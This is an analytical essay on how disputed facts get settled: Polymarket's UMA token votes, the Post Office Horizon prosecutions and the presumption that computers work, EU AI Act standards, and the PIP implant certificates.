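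Many voters have another reason to prefer one answer because they have bet on the result. Barron's, the magazine Devor writes for, took a random sample of 50 disputed markets and found that in 36 of them at least one voter had a bet on the result. All of those voters voted in line with their bets. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that found a voter with a direct stake in only about one dispute in five. The two analyses probably matched voters to bets in different ways. A vote that agrees with a bet doesn't prove dishonesty, since someone who believes the answer is Yes will naturally buy Yes and vote for it. Lambur told Barron's that the conflicted votes it found had not changed any outcome.

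### The price of a false answer

UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote would cost more than anyone could gain from it, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). But an attacker can resell the tokens after the vote, so the attack loses money only if the tokens' total value falls by more than the attacker wins.

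Suppose holders of 21 million tokens vote for the truth, close to the average turnout that The Defiant's figures imply for mid-2025. An attacker then needs 39 million tokens, or 65% of the 60 million voting. At the May 2026 price of 51 cents each, they cost about $20 million. Shares in the false answer are cheap once the true one is obvious, so the attacker buys 16 million of them at 5 cents each, for $0.8 million. When the false answer wins the vote, the attacker collects $16 million, a gain of $15.2 million on the shares.

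| Fall in the token's price after the attack | Loss on the tokens | Attacker's overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $13.2 million profit |
| 50% | $10 million | $5.2 million profit |
| 90% | $18 million | $2.8 million loss |

The attack is profitable unless the token loses more than about three-quarters of its value. This calculation leaves out some obstacles. Buying 39 million of the roughly 90 million tokens in existence would push the price up, and someone has to be willing to sell the attacker all those shares. Polymarket might also refund the victims or refuse to pay.

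Existing holders have an easier task. *SoK* found that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 more than 65%. If the owners of those 13 wallets colluded, they wouldn't need to buy any tokens and would risk only a fall in the value of those they already had. A single large holder needs even fewer tokens if others are likely to follow its vote, as perhaps happened in the minerals market.

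Polymarket argues that penalties discourage anyone from voting against "a verifiable outcome". But the penalties fall on voters in the minority, so if an attack succeeds, the honest voters pay them and the attacker receives a share.

The token's price is also unrelated to the size of the bets it protects. It peaked at $33.77 in February 2021, when 39 million tokens would have cost $1.3 billion. By May 2026, all the UMA tokens in existence were worth about $46 million. *SoK* warns of a spiral in which a successful attack lowers the token's price and makes the next attack cheaper.

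Liu and colleagues propose linking the two by letting a vote proceed only when voters have put at least G / f at risk, where G is what an attacker could gain from a false answer and f is the fraction of the votes the attacker needs. With the figures above, that is $15.2 million / 0.65, or about $23.4 million. Anyone who thought the result was false could appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stake behind it and use the money to compensate the losers. Their proof that manipulation would be unprofitable assumes that a correct answer exists and that the reviewer finds it, so it would not have helped much with the suit.

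Another design, Kleros, draws jurors at random from people who have staked tokens, favoring those with larger stakes. Each appeal doubles the jury and adds one, so a panel of 3 becomes 7, then 15, then 31, which quickly makes bribery expensive. But Kleros still pays jurors for agreeing with one another.

### A company that decides for itself

Polymarket's main rival, Kalshi, makes the final decision on all its markets. A spokesperson told Barron's that the company avoids disputes by carefully wording its contracts to cover every possible event. Careful wording may prevent fewer disputes than that implies. Wen and colleagues had models predict from markets' rules which ones would end in a dispute, and the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that most disputes come from events and conflicting reports.

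The stronger argument for a named authority is that people know whom to blame. A trader who loses money because of a bad ruling by Kalshi can complain to its regulator or sue the company. The weakness is that a briber or a government has to pressure only one organisation, which may also prefer the answer that pleases its biggest customers. An attacker trying to control a token vote has to win over or outbid many strangers, at least when token ownership is widely spread.

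Polymarket has kept some of this authority without consistently accepting the responsibility. Its clarification settled the Trump–Xi market but had no effect on the minerals vote. In 2024 it publicly rejected a UMA ruling on whether Trump's son Barron was involved with a cryptocurrency, and refunded traders. It did not refund the minerals traders, although it disagreed with that result too.

US regulators forced Polymarket offshore in early 2022, and by July 2026 it was campaigning to win back American customers, according to ABC News' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). Its own staff now decide the answers on its US platform, while the international platform, which accounts for most of the trading, still uses UMA. On 6 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported that a market was in final review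 after two proposed answers were challenged. UMA now lets only approved parties propose answers, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. That should reduce premature proposals, but it doesn't change who votes.

Regulation has focused on questions other than how markets settle. According to Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote*, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission asserts authority over contracts on events, and Polymarket has bought a federally licensed exchange. In September, Cohen (2026) reported new deposit limits and help with addiction in *Polymarket is facing calls for more regulation. It’s introducing sportsbook-style safeguards*. These measures are voluntary and don't affect settlement.

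The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) describes a complaint that two losing traders filed in New York on 3 July. The market asked whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by the end of May. A regulatory filing showed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, but the filing came out after the deadline, and UMA's voters chose No. The traders are suing Polymarket and its chief executive, alleging breach of contract and deceptive practices, although anonymous token holders chose the answer.

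## Computer records as proof in English courts

Traders who dispute a UMA vote can usually see the same photographs and filings as the voters. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of Britain's post offices, couldn't see the records behind the figures that led to their prosecution. Those figures came from Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that the Post Office began introducing in 1999.

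Horizon recorded every sale and payment at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. Horizon's figure was the oracle, so an error in it could cause a false reject, making a branch look short when no money was missing.

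Subpostmasters' contracts made them liable for losses they caused through carelessness or error. In practice the Post Office demanded that they repay any shortfall unless they could show another cause. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and subpostmasters had to accept it before they could start the next accounting period. Some who couldn't pay declared cash they didn't have so that they could open the next morning, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting. It was the alleged victim in these cases, but it also investigated them and brought most of the prosecutions itself, as English law allows.

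### A £24,000 shortfall from one bug

In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser gave the High Court's judgment on the software in Bates v Post Office, a claim by about 550 subpostmasters. A technical appendix goes through the alleged bugs one by one. One of them takes its name from Dalmellington, a Scottish village where a subpostmistress moved £8,000 in cash from her main branch to a smaller one in October 2015. She scanned the barcode on the pouch of cash, and Horizon recorded its arrival. The screen should then have closed, but it stayed open. She pressed Enter again, and each press recorded the same pouch as a new delivery:

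| Press of Enter | Cash received, according to Horizon | Cash in the branch from this pouch | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £8,000 | £8,000 | £0 |
| Second | £16,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Third | £24,000 | £8,000 | £16,000 |
| Fourth | £32,000 | £8,000 | £24,000 |

Anyone who saw only the final balance would have thought £24,000 had gone missing. The four entries shared a pouch number, so someone who knew to look for duplicates could find the mistake. Fujitsu searched and found 112 duplicates at 88 branches over the previous five years, of which staff had already corrected all but four. The Post Office argued that such corrections made lasting losses rare. That is a fair point about cash transfers, because the sender also records the amount, but an error in a transaction that nobody else recorded would be much harder to correct.

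With roughly 11,500 branches, the Post Office had about 690,000 monthly branch accounts over five years, so this bug affected about one in 6,000. A witness could have truthfully told a jury that Horizon nearly always recorded deliveries correctly. But juries saw branches where Horizon and the cash disagreed, not a random sample of accounts. Suppose thieves had caused another 112 shortfalls in the same period. The bug would then have caused half of the 224 shortfalls.

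Fraser concluded that the first version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He found that its replacement also had many bugs, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records from outside without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible.

### Section 69 and its repeal

The law once required some proof that a computer worked. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the main part of section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The section barred courts from admitting a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it unless someone showed two things. First, there were no reasonable grounds to think that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. Second, the computer had been "operating properly",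 or any fault had not affected the document.

In July 1995 the head of the Post Office's criminal law division wrote to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to complain about this rule. According to the Law Gazette, the division head called it "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and asked for a presumption that the machine was in working order, explaining that the Post Office might need computerised accounts to prosecute subpostmasters.

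The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, in a report on hearsay. The Post Office got what it wanted, but the letter need not have been decisive, because the Commission had several reasons of its own:

- Most computer errors were either obvious or came from someone entering the wrong data, and section 69 did nothing about wrong data.
- As computers became more complex and joined networks, it was getting harder to find anyone who could vouch for them.
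- People sometimes needed to rely on a printout from somebody else's computer, and they had no means of proving that it had worked.
- The section applied to a printout that a party put in evidence, but not to an expert's opinion based on the same printout.

The first of these reasons now looks the weakest, because the error at Dalmellington was not obvious from the branch's total, and the £8,000 was the right amount. The second reason is truer today than it was then.

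Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice explains that if a defendant can show that the software may not have worked correctly, the side relying on it must prove that it did.

Section 69 had been easy to satisfy, so its repeal is probably not to blame for everything that followed. In a shoplifting case in 1993, the House of Lords accepted the evidence of a store detective who was familiar with the shop's tills. Fujitsu's witnesses in Horizon cases kept using the section's wording for years after the repeal, stating that the system had been operating properly at all material times. They would probably have signed the same statements if the law had still required them.

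### Who had the error records

A defendant needed evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption. Fujitsu held that evidence in a log of known errors and roughly 200,000 fault reports. A defendant who asked for these records had to explain why they were relevant, which was hard without knowing what faults they described. The Post Office resisted disclosing the log even in Bates, where the claimants had experienced lawyers and outside funding.

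Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, had no lawyer when the Post Office sued him for about £26,000. In 2007 a judge held that Castleton had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him. The ruling depended on his signature more than on any presumption about computers, but it left him with the same impossible task of proving the accounts wrong.

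Seema Misra went on trial in Guildford in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £75,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's error records and did not get them. Less than two weeks before the trial, the Fujitsu engineer due to be the prosecution's expert described in writing a new bug that made some branches' accounts disagree with the Post Office's central records. The Post Office did not tell her lawyers about it. The bug was in a later version of Horizon than the one she had used, so it could not have caused her shortfall, but it would have helped them question the system's reliability. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

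The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof, because it had treated a shortfall on an unreliable system as a definite loss and left defendants to prove that there had been no loss.

### How many convictions

The Law Gazette writes that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, while the Ministry of Justice refers only to "hundreds". News reports sometimes give 900 as the number of prosecutions. Another common figure, about 700, covers only the cases the Post Office brought itself. Other bodies, including the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) and the public prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland, brought the rest. None of these totals is a count of innocent people, because some cases did not depend on Horizon. The Court of Appeal dismissed three of the 42 appeals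 in the 2021 case for that reason.

Appeals were slow and many people never brought one, so in May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions at once through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. The Act covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland; Scotland passed its own. It applies to theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences by people who worked in branches using Horizon. It excludes cases that the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted and those that the Court of Appeal had already considered. Nobody had to show that a bug had caused a particular shortfall, and ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some guilty people too.

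Taxpayers have funded the compensation. Headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* suggest that in November 2026 Fujitsu had still not settled its contribution and police were focusing on 15 suspects.

### The Capture appeals

Before Horizon, some branches did their accounts with Capture, a program the Post Office introduced in 1992. Unlike Horizon, Capture was not networked. In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for subpostmasters since he was an MP, said that Capture relied on floppy disks that became corrupted and that the program itself was wrong.

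The government has agreed to pay compensation for Capture, but the 2024 Act doesn't cover Capture convictions. Anyone with one has to apply to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can refer the case to the Court of Appeal. Beamish thought there were fewer than 30 such cases. The first was on its way to the court in March 2026. The woman convicted had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result. The Post Office opposed the appeal, although it had told Beamish when he first raised Capture that it had no information about the system.

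*Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported in June that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe. By mid-November a third conviction had gone to the appeal court, according to a Justice Gap headline listed on NewsNow.

Section 69 was in force the whole time Capture was in use. If these convictions are unsafe, the section did not prevent them. It may never have come up in some of the cases, because a prosecutor doesn't have to prove anything about a computer when the defendant pleads guilty.

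### Proposals for a new rule

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 and closed the exercise that April. By February 2026 it had not announced a decision. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, then tried to force one by proposing amendments to the Victims and Courts Bill. Her first would have restored section 69. Her second, in March, would have abolished the presumption but let undisputed evidence in without further proof. Others have suggested narrower changes:

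| Proposal | When the prosecution would have to show that a system was reliable |
|---|---|
| Restore section 69 (Chakrabarti, February) | Whenever it relies on a document from a computer |
| Test disputed evidence (Chakrabarti, March) | When the defence can reasonably challenge the evidence |
| Disclose known bugs first | When the disclosed records raise a doubt |
| Divide evidence by type (Ministry of Justice) | Only for evidence that software generated, with the exact test left open |
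| Divide cases by importance (the minister) | Perhaps only when a conviction would rest solely or mainly on a computer |
| Keep the presumption | When the defence shows that the system may have failed |

Baroness Levitt, the justice minister in the Lords and a former judge, gave the main objection to the first of these. In the February debate, which Parallel Parliament also records, she accepted that the presumption can be an "enormous obstacle for defendants". But she said that computer evidence now includes text messages, emails, GPs' medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency. She feared the criminal courts could come to a standstill if prosecutors had to prove each of these systems sound.

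Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, answered by citing a letter from Levitt herself. By his account in Parallel Parliament, she had explained that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must pass formal tests before anyone can rely on their output, and that India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. He pointed out that those countries' courts had not ground to a halt. That is some evidence against the minister's fear, but the comparison is loose because French and German judges take a larger part in gathering evidence than English judges do.

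Chakrabarti's March amendment addresses the objection more directly. Most text messages would be admitted without further proof, because nobody disputes that the phone recorded them correctly. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a reasonable challenge. A subpostmaster who lacked the error records and could say only that the money should have been there might fail that test. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could argue that a system was wrong without proper access to it.

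The barrister Paul Marshall and eight colleagues had proposed an answer in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, a 2020 paper for the Ministry of Justice. A party relying on computer evidence would first have to disclose the system's known errors and show how its operators record and correct them. If this raised no doubt about the system, the court could go on presuming that it worked. Otherwise, that party would have to prove that the faults hadn't affected the evidence.

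This seems the best of the proposals, because it puts the first duty on the side that has the records, and a well-run company should already have most of them. It would probably have changed the course of Misra's trial. But a list of known bugs from 2013 might not have included the Dalmellington bug, which duplicated deliveries for five years before Fujitsu traced the cause.

The Ministry of Justice preferred to divide evidence by type. It would include accounting systems such as Horizon and fraud-detection software, and exclude what a device has "merely captured or recorded", such as photographs, emails and breathalyser readouts. The technology lawyer Sam De Silva told the Law Gazette that this line might be hard to draw, because even simple devices may contain software. A breathalyser, for instance, calculates its result from a sensor reading.

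In February, Levitt suggested concentrating on cases that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence. That would cover Misra's case, where the shortfall was the reason to think a crime had happened at all. The approach would be harder to apply where other evidence seems to confirm the computer's figure but depends on it. For example, a subpostmaster may have made a false declaration of cash only because Horizon showed a loss, even though the declaration looks like separate proof of dishonesty.

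### Artificial intelligence in the debate

Chakrabarti and Kidron cited AI as a reason not to wait. In February, according to Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti said that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) had made the presumption more dangerous. In March, Kidron also pointed to the false statements that AI systems produce. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law-reform charity JUSTICE, made a similar argument.

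PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry of Justice that section 69 and the presumption are both out of date. Some of the systems it studies give probabilities, for example when they help to identify a suspect. Such a system can work as its designers intended and still pick out the wrong person, so proof that it was "operating properly" would not show that the result was right.

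Deepfakes are a different problem, since the software that makes them may be working perfectly. A court needs to know where a recording came from. The Ministry of Justice's proposed dividing line would not help much, because video footage is on its list of evidence to exclude.

### What the government promised

Levitt met the peers before the March debate. Arbuthnot came away thinking she was determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run, rather than through an Act. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on that basis. She said she trusted the minister to keep working on the rules and guidance for prosecutors, and that her fellow campaigners should accept the minister's invitation to stay involved. The Bill became law that spring without her amendment.

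The draft rules went to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the committee of judges and lawyers that writes them. According to its *1 May 2026 minutes*, the committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. It then approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers.

The draft does much less than the amendment would have. It is meant to make lawyers comply with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 sets conditions for using business records as evidence. Section 129 applies when a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, and requires proof that the information was accurate. But section 129 expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set. At Dalmellington, a prosecutor could have proved that the £8,000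 was accurate despite the £24,000 error.

Stricter rules might require an Act of Parliament. According to its *12 June 2026 minutes*, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee agreed that its rules could not determine when courts admit expert evidence, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also a common law rule. Arbuthnot said in March that the plan "leaves in place the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable, and he asked for the civil courts' rules to change as well.

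The next set of rule changes left out even the modest draft. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* places the draft in Part 20 of the rules, which covers hearsay, but *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* did not change Part 20. The committee signed those rules in June, and most of them took effect on 5 October.

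## Product standards and certificates in European law

English courts presume that a computer worked properly without asking what standard it met. European Union law presumes that a product meets the relevant legal requirements only if the company followed a published technical standard. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies this rule to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help the police.

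The Act's own requirements are broad. A high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", for instance, and an engineer can't test for that without knowing what is appropriate. EU product laws have left such details to technical standards since 1985. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

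1. The European Parliament and the member states pass a law with general requirements.
2. The Commission asks a standards organisation to write technical standards that support the law.
3. A committee of experts drafts each standard. The organisation puts the draft out to public consultation and then normally holds a formal vote of its members.
4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the law and with its own request.
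5. If it is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

From then on, a product that meets the standard has a "presumption of conformity". Under Article 40 of the AI Act, this means authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

For AI, the European Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts the standards. The request, *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Each standard must have an Annex Z that links its clauses to the articles of the AI Act, so that readers can see which requirements the standard does not cover.

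The standard is the oracle here, and providers of most standalone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices. Companies may prove compliance without using the standards, but that takes more work and carries more risk. Legislators evidently expected some false accepts, because Article 82 of the AI Act lets authorities act against a compliant system that is still dangerous.

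### Who decides what "accuracy" and "bias" mean

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 50 of them are suitable. One system rejects everybody, and another makes a real attempt to choose:

| | Rejects everybody | Tries to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants put forward | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Unsuitable applicants rejected | 950 of 950 | 850 of 950 |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 95% | 89% |

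The useless system scores better on the most familiar measure of accuracy. The Commission anticipated this problem. In its request, it defines accuracy as the system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed" and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure.

That defines the word but doesn't set how accurate a system has to be. Under the request, JTC 21 must write standards that require providers "to select, declare, and reliably measure" their accuracy metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee should also set metrics for particular kinds of system where this is justified. Legislators chose the word "appropriate", Commission officials defined "accuracy", a private committee decides how to measure it, and the provider being judged chooses the level it must reach,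 within any limits the committee sets. Under a weak standard, the provider of the first system in the table could declare an accuracy of 95%.

The wording on bias also gives companies a say in what counts as bias. A trade-union newsletter, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), reports that the draft bias standard "includes bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The provider develops the system and the deployer uses it, so a person whose application the system rejects is neither. A lender might be happy with a bias against certain postcodes if it reduces bad debts.

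The word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, and the drafters were still working when the newsletter came out. The Act requires providers to look for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, whether or not the provider considers them unwanted. A standard that covered only unwanted bias would be too weak, and the Commission ought to refuse it or limit the presumption of conformity it gives.

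The request bars a committee from writing a standard that contradicts the Act's definitions, and where the two differ, the Act's definition prevails. But the Act doesn't define "accuracy" or "bias", so for those words the only limits are the request itself and what the legislators intended. The contents page of CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18286* (2025) shows several pages of definitions, including a group of "terms relating to the AI Act".

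Many companies hoped to rely on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Commission refused to accept it for the AI Act's rules on quality management because of "foundational differences" over what risk means. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. A company could therefore manage risk well in ISO's sense while its product harms other people.

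### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 doesn't publish who employs its experts. The Commission says even the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct also forbids them to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that it had no official statistics but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

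Both could be right. A questionnaire counts participants without measuring how much time each one spends, and a large company can pay someone to work on drafts and attend meetings for years, while a charity's expert attends when she can. "Independents" may also include consultants with clients in the industry. The complaint asked for consultants to declare their clients, which would help settle the matter.

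The EU does pay four organisations to represent people who would otherwise have little say. The Commission's reply gives their average annual grants, which cover standards of every kind and not only those for AI:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average annual grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
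| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 |

This gives the organisations some influence. SBS leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group, but ECOS seems only to follow the AI work from a distance. The Commission acknowledges that these organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process and with a shortage of people who understand standards.

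About 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC. They included representatives of a children's rights group and of Europe's equality bodies. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers of JTC 21. They can't vote and don't draft, but they explain the law and point out problems. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found faults in their level of detail, scope and structure. Later that year the Commission found that the cybersecurity draft needed many improvements, so its drafters began a comprehensive rewrite.

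### The shortcut and the postponement

The standards were very late. The deadline of 31 August 2025 was already unrealistic when the Commission set it in its June request. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures that the two organisations' technical boards adopted in October. A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the organisations would skip the formal vote.

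Under this shortcut, comments from the consultation would wait for the next version of the standard. The first version might therefore come out with a serious gap that a commenter had already reported, and companies could rely on it until the next version. The Commission's review is the main protection against this, since a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes a reference to it. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary.

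The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed to start them only once standards or other compliance tools were ready, with final deadlines that would apply even if they were not (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, briefing for the European Parliament). Industry groups broadly supported a delay, though one asked for fixed dates instead. Consumer and civil society groups objected. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it did not carry out a separate impact assessment.

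Under the final law, the rules will apply from fixed dates, 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

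The first standard to reach the end of the process was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, gives its adoption date as 12 July and says it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference. It did go through a formal vote. Danish Standards, which runs the committee's secretariat, described the position of the others in July:

| Subject | Draft | Stage in July 2026 |
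|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In consultation until 20 August |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation finished, comments under review |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

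The general standard on accuracy and robustness is missing from that list, although ETUC had expected its consultation to begin in February.

EN 18286 concerns Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing, documenting and correcting their products. Good procedures make good products more likely, and the standard should help companies that did not know where to start. But a company that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption that its system is accurate or fair, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in claiming that "this standard changes everything". How far the Article 40 presumption applies to EN 18286 is also arguable, because the Commission's request describes that presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. In its reply to the Ombudsman, though, the Commission treats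 Article 17 as something a standard can cover.

### Private authors of public rules

The Commission defends leaving the drafting to experts largely on practical grounds. Turning a law into tests takes detailed technical knowledge, and much of it is in the companies that build AI, which are also the standards' main users. Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answers that such a rule would exclude every AI provider from JTC 21. That objection has some merit, since Commission officials blame the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

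This is a good argument for letting engineers decide how to measure a system's errors, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how many errors are acceptable. An engineer can establish that a hiring system misses one suitable applicant in five, and that it misses more women than men. Whether an employer should be allowed to use it anyway is a political question, and technical experts have no special authority to answer it. If the committee avoids the question by letting each provider choose, a private company makes the judgement.

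The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder to describe standards as a purely private matter. In James Elliott Construction (2016), an Irish builder had laid crushed stone under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the floors, and the builder sued the supplier. The Court held that it could interpret the European standard for such stone because the standard was part of EU law, even though a private organisation had written it. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard, which lets a product onto the market, did not decide whether the stone was good enough under the contract.

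The second ruling, Public.Resource.Org (2024), concerned access to standards. CEN and its members sell copies of them, and two non-profit organisations wanted to read those on toy safety without paying. The Court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing these standards because they form part of EU law.

The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that drafts, minutes and lists of participants have no legal effect, so the ruling doesn't cover them, and that releasing them could harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had taken no position on documents about the drafting process. By the Commission's reasoning, the public has had a right to see EN 18286 since October but has no right to find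 out who argued for its wording.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards organisations to be more open. If a published standard turns out to be inadequate, the Parliament or a member state, but not a rejected job applicant, can formally object, and the Commission can then withdraw the reference.

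### The PIP breast implants

In the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the standard was adequate and the company ignored it. PIP made silicone breast implants in the south of France and sold them to several hundred thousand women around the world. In March 2010 French inspectors found that it was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. A British government review in 2012 found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely as others to rupture or leak, but found no evidence that the gel caused long-term illness.

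PIP could sell the implants throughout the EU because they had a valid certificate. EU law required approval from a "notified body", an organisation that a member state authorises to assess products. Manufacturers choose and pay their own. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, in 1997. The medical devices directive then in force distinguished between what a notified body had to do and what it could do:

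| Check | Was it compulsory? |
|---|---|
| Assess the manufacturer's quality system | Yes |
| Examine the file describing the implant's design | Yes |
| Inspect the manufacturer periodically | Yes |
| Visit without warning | No, but allowed |
| Test the implants | No, but allowed where necessary |
| Examine the manufacturer's business records | No general duty |

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted telling staff to hide the industrial gel from the inspectors. A French court convicted him of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

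The inspectors compared PIP's documents and procedures with the requirements, and the documents described a good implant. Analysing the gel from one implant would have been a better test. Checking the purchase ledger might have been better too, because a factory that buys too little approved gel for the number of implants it sells must be using something else.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017 the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The Court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and that national law decides whether a patient can claim damages from one that fails to meet its obligations.

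The duty to investigate thus begins when something looks wrong. PIP's staff worked to hide any sign of a problem, and announced visits gave them time to do so.

Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim that June because TÜV Rheinland had had no such evidence. French courts took longer and changed direction several times:

- In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to distributors and more than 1,600 women.
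- In 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision.
- In October 2018 France's highest civil court overturned the reversal and sent the case to Paris.
- In May 2021 the Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

So women with the same implants and the same certificate could get different rulings depending on where they sued. They sued the certifier partly because the manufacturer, PIP, had collapsed in 2010 and its insurance covered only harm in France.

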